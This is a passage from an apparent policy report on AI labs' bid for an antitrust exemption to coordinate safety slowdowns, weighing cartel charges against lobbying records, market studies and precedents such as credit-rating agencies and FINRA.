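- The attorney general could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove this. Even if they succeeded, a court could still stop them if the attorney general showed that their conduct was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

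The bill's sharing rules follow a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from exchanging information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, partly because the agencies could not prevent lawsuits by private parties or under state law, and 20 months later Congress passed an exemption for sharing warnings and technical help. An agreement to hold back products restricts competition far more directly, so the precedent supports the bill's sharing rules much better than its provisions on such agreements.

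The second part has several gaps. Companies must notify the Justice Department but need not wait for its approval, and the bill sets no end date for restrictions. The department must keep the notice secret and may use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Customers and competitors could still sue over conduct the bill did not protect, but they might never learn of an agreement unless the companies announced it.

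The bill also gives the attorney general only narrow grounds for stopping an agreement. Suppose three labs delayed a model for a year, proved that their only purpose was security, and made the world slightly safer while prices doubled. The attorney general could not stop them, because the remaining ground is an increase in security risk, not harm to customers.

There is also a gap in the clause against abuse, which bans price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising and boycotts. It applies to sharing information but not to agreements on delay. Latta's amendment, filed in the House Rules Committee (2026) a month earlier, also attached the clause to only one of its provisions. Price-fixing would remain illegal anyway, since it is not a way of limiting the use or release of AI. A boycott is harder to classify. If three labs agreed to refuse a start-up access to their models because they considered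 its security poor, they could describe this as limiting the use of AI. They would have to prove their motive, but the start-up could not rely on the ban on boycotts.

The labs could use the same provision to agree not to publish weights, arguing that a hostile state might deploy them. The agreement would bind only the labs that joined it, and they would still have to show that the danger was real enough to explain their conduct. But the bill does not require them to compare that danger with the danger from models that anyone can already download.

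The main protection against all this is the strict requirement of an exclusive purpose. A delay that saves a company billions of dollars raises the suspicion that saving money was part of the purpose, and one careless email could support that suspicion. The company's lawyers may therefore remain nervous about the agreements the bill is meant to allow. Amendments could make the rules clearer for everyone by requiring approval within a few weeks, an expiry date and a public summary, and by extending the ban on boycotts to agreements on delay.

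The bill is one of several attempts. Ashley Gold of Semafor reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By October, companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase means creating barriers that keep competitors out of a market.

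### The cartel charge

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree not to compete, usually by limiting production or raising prices. Aidan Gomez called the labs' arrangement "a cartel by any other name" the day after Amodei's September essay appeared. He objects that a few dominant companies in Silicon Valley would set the safety rules for the whole world and decide how fast the technology develops. He thinks they use fear to justify bending competition law.

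As precedents for this, Gomez cites the credit-rating agencies that American regulators favoured from 1975 and the exemption European car makers obtained in 1985. The car makers had argued that vehicles were complex and dangerous, so manufacturers needed control over who could sell and repair them. A lab could similarly control the businesses that depend on it by claiming that only approved companies can safely adapt its models.

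Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), but they also suggest a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. They object to the legal immunity but accept that the labs might need to talk. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, Law360 reported in September in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

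The charge makes economic sense. Suppose three labs each spend $20 billion a year on new models, and half of that only wins customers from one another. If one lab cuts that half, it loses customers. If all three cut it together, each saves $10 billion and keeps its market share, while customers wait longer for better models. The labs save the same amount whether they slow down out of fear or greed. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presents this as a reason companies might agree to coordinate, but an antitrust prosecutor might quote it as grounds for blocking the agreement.

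Gomez also has commercial reasons for his position. Cohere sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and offers to run them on the customers' own premises. Customers who worry about depending on rules made by three American labs are likely buyers. Cohere would gain if only those labs slowed down, but it could suffer if they could set terms for everyone. Gomez could still be right about the cartel, and Amodei about the danger, whatever their motives. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive who does not run a competing lab, has also made the charge.

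How well the charge fits depends on which plan the critics mean.

| Claim | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A few labs would write the rules | The three labs' planned body; partly Hassabis's plan | Amodei's June plan and OpenAI's blueprint, which leave the final decision to government |
| They would decide how fast AI develops | The coordination in Amodei's September essay; delays under the Banks–Schiff bill | Speed limits that Congress sets |
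| They would choose their own judges | The planned body, unless it adopts outside checks | Testing by a federal agency |
| They would shut out small firms | Any plan that restricts the models on which small firms build | The testing duties themselves, which spare weaker or smaller models |

The cartel charge fits best when the labs write the standard, agree on the pace and obtain immunity for both, with no government body able to overrule them. No proposal in the first table meets all of these conditions. But the planned body and the exemption are separate efforts that could come into force together, and a critic who judged each alone could miss their combined effect.

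One practical way to tell a cartel from a safety agreement is to look at how it deals with outsiders, because a competitor that stays out of a cartel will take its customers. Chinese developers, whose open models are only months behind, would soon undercut three labs that slowed down just to avoid competing. The labs would profit from a long slowdown only if they could also hold those developers back or stop customers from using their models. A slowdown combined with rules that kept open models off the market would therefore be stronger evidence of a cartel than a slowdown alone. It would not be conclusive, since a lab that sincerely feared open models would want the same rules.

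### The replies

The labs' defenders can point out that several plans would give outsiders power over the labs. Under Amodei's June proposal, the government could stop Anthropic from selling its product, a power that a cartel would be unlikely to request. This is a good reply to Gomez on that proposal, though an established firm can still gain from a costly rule it can obey. The reply does not apply to the labs' planned body, which reportedly would have no government oversight, or to the Accord, which nobody can enforce.

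If the government licensed only a few private testers, published no criteria for new ones and let the labs pay them, it would repeat the arrangement with the rating agencies that Gomez criticises. Published criteria and payment from a common fund would avoid much of this.

Embedded evaluators would weaken another reply to the charge, that the labs are too fierce rivals to sustain a cartel. Cartels often collapse because each member can gain by secretly producing more than it promised. Evaluators would make such cheating harder, because they could see whether a lab was training a larger model than it had agreed to. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing, and a safety agreement would be worth little without them. But they would also put a trusted inspector inside every member, which most cartels lack. This is a reason for evaluators to report to the public or a regulator,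 and not only to the labs that signed the agreement.

Some advocates of AI safety think the labs' voluntary plans are too weak, which makes it harder to dismiss the fear of AI as a pretext that the labs invented. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They asked for mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws (ARI, 2026). These groups share the labs' concern about catastrophe and Gomez's concern about who writes the rules.

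The labs can also complain that Washington has given them contradictory advice. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) collects the responses to Amodei's September essay. David Sacks, who shaped the administration's approach to AI, told the labs to go ahead and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Kevin Hassett, speaking for the administration, wanted the private sector to run any slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. A month later, the administration called the request for an exemption moat-digging.

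Sacks is right that a lab can slow down alone without permission, but it may need permission to coordinate a slowdown with its competitors. A lab that expects to lose the race will want them to slow down too. The government could set the limit itself, which would make an exemption unnecessary. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were moving in that direction in September. Their draft included a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, though it would also override state laws.

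This is also the best response to Ferguson. A company could want regulation in the long run and an exemption until then without contradicting itself, because Congress can take years and Amodei thinks the danger may be months away. An exemption for that purpose should end when the regulation begins, because a permanent one would give the labs a reason to prefer their own agreement to a law.

### The alternatives

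The smallest change would be for the agencies to explain how they interpret current law. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether labs needed an exemption to coordinate the release of new abilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many of them welcomed guidance, including faster answers to companies that ask whether a particular plan is lawful. One expert recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

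Guidance would help considerably with warnings between labs, which are probably lawful already. It would offer less protection for an agreement to delay, because private parties and states could still sue. A company that wanted protection from those suits would need a law. The experts' answers suggest dividing the Banks–Schiff bill into guidance or a narrow exemption for sharing information, and a government decision for each joint delay.

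As an alternative, Gomez proposes "evidenced standards", meaning rules based on scientific evidence and open to wider participation. But the labs hold most of the evidence about their newest models, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. If only three members of a fifty-member standards committee could see the test results, the other members would still depend on those three. Gomez's proposal therefore needs a rule that compels labs to give evidence to independent researchers. Such a rule would be harder to obtain than seats on a committee.

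California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private organisations of experts to set standards for AI systems and certify them. Certification would be voluntary, and developers who obtained it would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage. A separate bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct.

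The two bills address different weaknesses. SB 813 moves the drafting away from the labs, but a developer that wants legal protection may look for the most lenient certifier. Bova and colleagues found that private regulators stay vigilant only when somebody can take money back for what they miss, and a certificate that reduces liability removes one of the usual penalties for carelessness. AB 1405 would help the public identify bad auditors, but a register alone does not specify what auditors should test. California would need something like both bills, but the federal override that OpenAI and the Senate negotiators want could block both.

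The open-weights letter of July, by contrast, defends the right to publish models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, organised it. He too has a commercial motive, because Nvidia profits when many companies need chips to run their own models. Signatories such as OpenAI and Google can consistently defend open weights while wanting common tests, but the letter did not settle what should happen when an open model fails one. The signatories could clarify their position by adding a rule that the planned body may not refuse a model merely because its weights are open.

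Jake Gold has proposed going further and making open weights compulsory. Under this rule, a lab could not use open knowledge to get ahead and then deny it to others, since everyone would receive each new model. Nor could labs agree among themselves to keep an ability scarce for long. But the rule would also spread every dangerous ability, with no way to withdraw it. A lab might spend less on training if its competitors could use the result immediately.

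A milder rule would require labs to publish a model only once freely available models had reached the same level. Publication would then add little danger, and researchers could study older models after their makers had retired them. Competitors would also benefit less, because they would already have something as good. Whether the rule would satisfy start-ups depends on how much they lose during the months when only a few labs have the best models.

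## Interviews, lobbying records and market data on who gains from the rules

Critics predict that safety rules will favour the companies that propose them. Interviews with people close to policymaking, records of political spending and studies of an earlier technology law allow a partial test of that prediction.

### What policy experts observed

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

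| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering debate towards some problems, measurements and rules and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing the researchers on whom officials rely | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing which facts officials see | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people they consider expert or important | 7 |
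| Media capture | Influencing journalists and coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Paying for campaigns, or giving officials presents | 4 |

One think-tank executive was concerned that labs' announcements of their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. California and New York have since required large developers to have such frameworks.

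Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said AI companies were not yet seeking regulatory barriers because they had not made their products a commercial success. That reason no longer applies, since OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The other thought such barriers irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is still true for a company that wants to train a frontier model from scratch, but a start-up that adapts free Chinese weights could lose a great deal from a rule against publishing them.

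A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, so that it can avoid further spending while its competitors have to reach its level. This motive fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. A European interviewee mentioned a different tactic, moving duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that deploy them. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a rule of this kind can make a product less safe.

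Most of the interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also warn against that conclusion.

Two years later, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances of 27 possible mechanisms. The most common kinds were shaping the public debate and breaking or contesting existing laws, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Like the interviews, these findings suggest that companies resist rules more than they demand burdensome ones. But a lawsuit is more likely to make the news than a private meeting about a technical standard, and Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure how far capture extends.

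### Lobbying disclosures

American companies must report their spending on federal lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent a record $1.6 million and OpenAI a record $1 million in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026), by which time Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025. In the third quarter, the two labs and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year before, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

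Older technology companies spend more on lobbying than Anthropic does. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta and Google as the biggest spenders. If lobbying money alone decided the rules, those three would have more influence over them than Anthropic.

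The amounts spent on lobbying do not show what a company asked for. Anthropic's lobbying subjects in the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company could lobby on safety standards to make them stricter or looser, or to have its own adopted.

### Two networks of election money

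Election spending reveals more about what the donors want, because AI money finances two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

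AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Most Republicans either network backed also lost in November, so spending is a poor measure of the influence gained.

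Some of the largest donors want fewer rules, which is evidence against the idea that the labs and their backers are united behind strict rules that would shut out everyone else. Both sides may still be pursuing their own interests. A light national rulebook would save every large developer money, and stricter safeguards might cost Anthropic less than its rivals because it already has many of them.

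Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the second network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's condition limits its direct role, but a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on elections.

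### Which bills the labs backed

The labs' positions on particular bills are better evidence of motive than their spending.

| Bill | What it asked of developers | What the labs did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strict duties for high-risk systems | OpenAI asked officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves | Became law, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
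| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, outside audits and liability for serious harm | OpenAI and Google opposed it; Anthropic sought amendments, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publishing a safety framework and following it | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count instead | Became law |
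| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as SB 53 | Anthropic supported it | Became law |

When *Time* magazine revealed OpenAI's request to European officials in 2023, the company was publicly calling for regulation. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted nearly all start-ups. A lab that wanted a barrier against new frontier rivals had some reason to welcome it. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, which suggests that they cared more about their own costs and liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* claims more broadly that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often exploited existing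 regulations.

Anthropic's motives are harder to infer. It persuaded legislators to drop a proposed state agency from SB 1047 and to narrow the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, then gave the weakened bill lukewarm support. A year later it endorsed SB 53, which requires a type of document that Anthropic already published. Anthropic gave up little by supporting that law, so its endorsement is equally weak evidence of public spirit and of a plot. Amodei's later proposal to let the government block releases could require Anthropic to give up far more.

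### Seats on the European standards committee

In Europe, companies also help draft the technical detail of the law. A joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the official standards under the EU AI Act, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of this committee and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society groups.

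The labs have less power than these figures suggest. Many of the corporate members represent companies that buy or adapt AI, and national standards bodies cast the formal votes. The committee also works mainly on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, rather than the dangerous abilities of frontier models. Still, a small charity cannot easily pay someone to attend years of technical meetings, and the same problem would arise in any body the American labs set up. One of Wei and colleagues' European interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the work of standards bodies, which takes only a few persistent members.

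### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the European Union in May 2018. Economists could use it as a natural experiment by comparing the companies and customers it covered with similar ones elsewhere, or by comparing the same market before and after the change.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category regulators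 watched most closely.

The effects on new products and investment look larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the law, and found that the rate at which new apps arrived fell by half. In a 2018 working paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States. Relative to American deals, the weekly number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised fell by 39.6%. That study covers only the law's first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it.

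These studies show that a rule written for the public's benefit can help the largest companies even when they did not want it. None of the studies compares the losses with the value of better privacy.

The result may not apply to frontier AI. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with few concessions to small firms, while SB 53 and the labs' proposals put most of their duties on a handful of large developers. If only the largest firms bear the compliance costs, market concentration could even fall.

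But much of the increase in concentration came from customers' choices. A website can be held responsible for what its suppliers do with personal data, so a well-known supplier looks safer. A hospital that would be liable for a faulty AI system might likewise prefer Anthropic to a start-up, even if the law exempted the start-up from every duty.

### Whether a $500 million threshold protects start-ups

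Supporters of SB 53 think its $500 million revenue threshold answers the charge that such laws crush small firms. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders finance Leading the Future, acknowledged that the law made allowances for start-ups. But he argued that it could still squeeze them out because it regulated how companies develop models.

For most start-ups, the direct cost is close to zero. Reaching the law's computing threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can pay for this can probably also pay someone to write a safety report. Some companies below the revenue line are also rich. Safe Superintelligence, founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product.

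The exemption helps a fast-growing start-up less, because the start-up faces the jump in costs from the earlier example when it outgrows the exemption. Large customers can also still demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

The threshold in a law also affects which companies gain from it. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested that a transparency law apply to companies with around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment. California set its revenue threshold at $500 million. Anthropic's spending test would have covered companies like Safe Superintelligence once they spent enough, even if they had little revenue, which makes sense if danger depends on what a company can build. Its proposal would also have bound more of its potential competitors.

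SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the dispute still rests more on reasoning than on measured costs. Researchers could settle part of it by asking exempt companies what they spend on compliance and how often customers turn them down for lacking a safety framework.

### Who should be responsible, and who should coordinate

The most extensive recent survey of expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations). They considered users and the public the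 most vulnerable.

Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Responsibility in this sense supports requiring the labs to act, but not letting them write the rules. A car maker is responsible for its brakes in all three ways, but has no right to set the legal standard for brakes. Saeri and colleagues also point out that incentives are misaligned when those responsible for a risk are not those most exposed to it.

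The experts also ranked competitive dynamics and the extreme centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics, in which a race leads developers to release unsafe systems, would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When the experts assumed practical countermeasures, power centralisation was still one of five risks with a chance above 10%, but competitive dynamics was not. On these estimates, society is more likely to control the race than to prevent a few actors from gaining too much power. An agreement that slowed the race by giving three labs control over the pace could therefore do more harm than good.

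These probabilities are averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues do not present them as forecasts with a tested record. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the results.

The lab employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 asked for coordination more directly. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. It lists 1,171 signatories, though Willison counted 1,324. The employees argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their request is narrower than the headlines about it. They want the option of slowing down, but do not ask for an immediate pause, an antitrust exemption or limits on open weights.

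Some of the signatories were senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Many signatories probably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, or more valuable if it also held back competitors. The statement is good evidence that the fear of racing is common inside several rival labs. It isn't evidence of a plan to exclude others, but it wouldn't prevent one, since it leaves open who would control the tools. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved, an approach that worries antitrust lawyers.

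### The argument from timing

The record of the past few years gives mixed support to some critics' view that the labs began warning of danger because cheap open models threatened their business. If that were the main cause, the labs should have asked for few rules when they were far ahead and for more each time open models caught up.

| Date | Competition from open models | What the labs asked for |
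|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead | Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models |
| January to May 2025 | China's DeepSeek published a model close to OpenAI's best reasoning model | Amodei urged tighter controls on chip exports; OpenAI sought relief from state laws, and Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" |
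| June 2026 | Open models were some months behind | Amodei proposed compulsory testing, and OpenAI a federal framework |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 came close to American models | OpenAI and Google signed the letter against restricting open weights; Anthropic did not |

OpenAI asked for strict rules when it had a large lead and opposed them soon after the DeepSeek shock, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the argument were right. Amodei's plan for compulsory testing also came before Kimi K3. The argument fits Anthropic's demand for export controls better, because fewer chips for Chinese developers would directly protect an American lab's lead. But the labs already had reason to worry about losing their lead in 2023. Less than two weeks before Altman's testimony, a leaked memo by a Google researcher warned that open models would overtake both Google and OpenAI.

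The timing of the labs' warnings does not show whether they were motivated by safety or profit, because either motive would have led them to raise the alarm in 2026. As models became better at hacking that year, the labs had more reason to fear misuse. Open models that followed a few months behind also had more to offer customers, which threatened the labs' profits.

### Hidden influence and unknown motives

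Wei and colleagues chose interviewees for their expertise, partly through personal contacts. As outsiders, the interviewees could describe what companies did in Washington and Brussels but had to guess why. They also saw a list of channels, which may have prompted some of their answers.

Public records leave out a lot. One interviewee recalled dinners for officials at which the hosts stretched the gift limits as far as they could. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Advertisements may not reveal what their sponsors want either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another that promoted a Texas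 Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

Even the totals depend on who is counted. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* tracker shows over $207 million, but that includes $42 million for Trump and $23.8 million for a cryptocurrency group, whose donors may have given for reasons other than AI.

A rise in lobbying spending also does not show whether companies sought new rules or were responding to other people's proposals. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, according to a count that the Project On Government Oversight cites. A company that only wanted to defend itself against such bills would also have hired more lobbyists.

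## Historical cases of industry-written standards and withheld research

Firms in finance and nuclear power wrote or shaped their own standards long before AI labs proposed to, and governments and scientists have often held back findings they thought dangerous. Enough time has passed to see how those decisions turned out.

### Credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, changed its rule on how much capital brokers must hold. The change let brokers count certain bonds at closer to their market value if "nationally recognized" agencies had graded them highly. The SEC's staff soon confirmed that these agencies were Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch.

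In his essay for Cohere, Gomez presents these three agencies as a warning about what the AI labs want. The SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) and later research support most of his account but also complicate it.

| Gomez's claim | The record |
|---|---|
| The SEC designated three firms in 1975 | Correct |
| It never published criteria for others to join | It adopted none before Congress stepped in in 2006, but its staff developed criteria in letters to applicants, and it published a proposed list in 1997 |
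| Only three firms had the status 25 years later | Correct, but the staff recognised four more between 1982 and 1991, all of which merged with or sold themselves to others on the list |
| The companies being graded paid the agencies | Correct, though the agencies had adopted this system by 1970, before the designation |

The staff's main criterion was whether the big users of ratings already trusted the agency. This would have been hard for a newcomer to meet, because investors had less reason to buy ratings that did not count under the rule.

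*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021), which draws on the SEC's archives, found that firms close to the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to make every broker use ratings, as the exchange's members already had to. The brokers' association supported the request. Several small brokers protested that the new capital rule as a whole would favour large firms, and one predicted that it would force nearly all small dealers out of business. This looks more like raising rivals' costs than like a plot by the rating agencies, though Gomez's comparison suggests that the agencies obtained the privilege for themselves.

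The SEC had good reason to doubt the ratings, since one agency had rated the Penn Central railway's debt "prime" until three weeks before the railway went bankrupt in 1970. Some officials wanted to rely on market prices instead, but the SEC chose ratings. Smith and Wright found no sign that anyone involved had considered the effect on competition between rating agencies.

The designation began as a shortcut for one capital rule, but it became difficult to remove as other authorities copied it. Congress wrote it into banking and mortgage laws, American states into insurance codes, and El Salvador into its securities law.

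The agencies rated the energy company Enron a good risk until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001. They also gave top grades to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Critics blame the fees that issuers pay the agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*. Frank Partnoy argues that the designation let the agencies prosper even as their ratings became less informative, while Richard Sylla considers it a minor detail.

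Congress reformed the system in 2006, removing a barrier that had stood for thirty years, but this did little to reduce the dominance of the original three agencies. By March 2024 ten agencies had the status, and the original three still took 91% of the revenue (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

AI labs would be in the position of bond issuers, so Gomez's example is a better argument against letting them choose and pay their testers than against letting them draft the rules.

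His other precedent concerns control over dependent businesses. In 1985 the European Commission exempted car makers' contracts with their dealers from part of competition law, which let a manufacturer choose its dealers and assign them territories. In 1998 the Commission fined Volkswagen 102 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro, for stopping Italian dealers from selling to German and Austrian customers who wanted lower prices. A court later reduced the fine. In 2002 the Commission replaced the exemption with a stricter one that gave independent repairers better access to technical information. The exemption did not allow rival manufacturers to agree on how fast to develop cars, so it is a poor precedent for a coordinated slowdown.

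### The brokers' regulator

Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. FINRA oversees more than 3,300 securities firms, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The firms must join and fund it, and the SEC supervises it. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), grew out of a 1938 law that extended supervised self-regulation to trading outside the stock exchanges.

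The NASD's worst documented failure involved the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted one price to buy a share and a higher one to sell it. They could quote in eighths of a dollar, but for many stocks they used only quarters. This kept the gap between the two prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, rather than as little as $125. Other dealers sometimes harassed those who narrowed the gap.

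In 1996 the SEC reported that the NASD had known of facts pointing to this practice by 1990 but had not investigated properly. Two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, drew public attention to it in 1994 with a study of price quotations. The NASD responded with denials and research meant to discredit them. Its contract with another economist had given it the right to block publication of the results for $1,000.

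Dealers held most of the seats on the committees that decided whether the NASD's staff could bring a disciplinary case. They were lenient with one another and hard on a group of smaller firms that traded through an automatic system the dealers disliked. In 1994 these firms filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to trade at their quoted prices. A committee excluded most of the complaints for reasons the rules did not allow. The NASD's New York office also delayed applications from similar firms and set entry conditions that were not in the NASD's rules.

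The SEC censured the NASD, which gave outsiders a majority on its board and promised to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. FINRA's board now has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

The reforms did not prevent later failures. American Banker's *Finra Reforms Urged to Catch Scammers* describes an internal review that found FINRA had not fully examined transactions at Bernard Madoff's firm, which ran a record fraud, and had repeatedly failed to follow up tips about a separate alleged $7 billion fraud. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, so having two regulators did not help his investors.

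More recent complaints are that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports a former enforcement chief's view that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label risky brokers "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm thought at least 13 qualified.

Thomas expects members of an AI body to want strict enforcement, because each rule will burden some labs more than others and the rest will want those labs checked. The NASD's dealers competed with one another, but they shared an interest in wide price gaps and instead used enforcement against firms that threatened them. Labs that all sell access to closed models might treat developers of open ones the same way.

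Thomas recommends an independent majority on the board. He also wants the supervising agency to decide who counts as a frontier developer, because existing members would define the term to suit themselves. But under his plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would have to obey the supervisor's rules without taking part in the body. Hassabis's plan is better on this point because it would put open-source representatives on the board.

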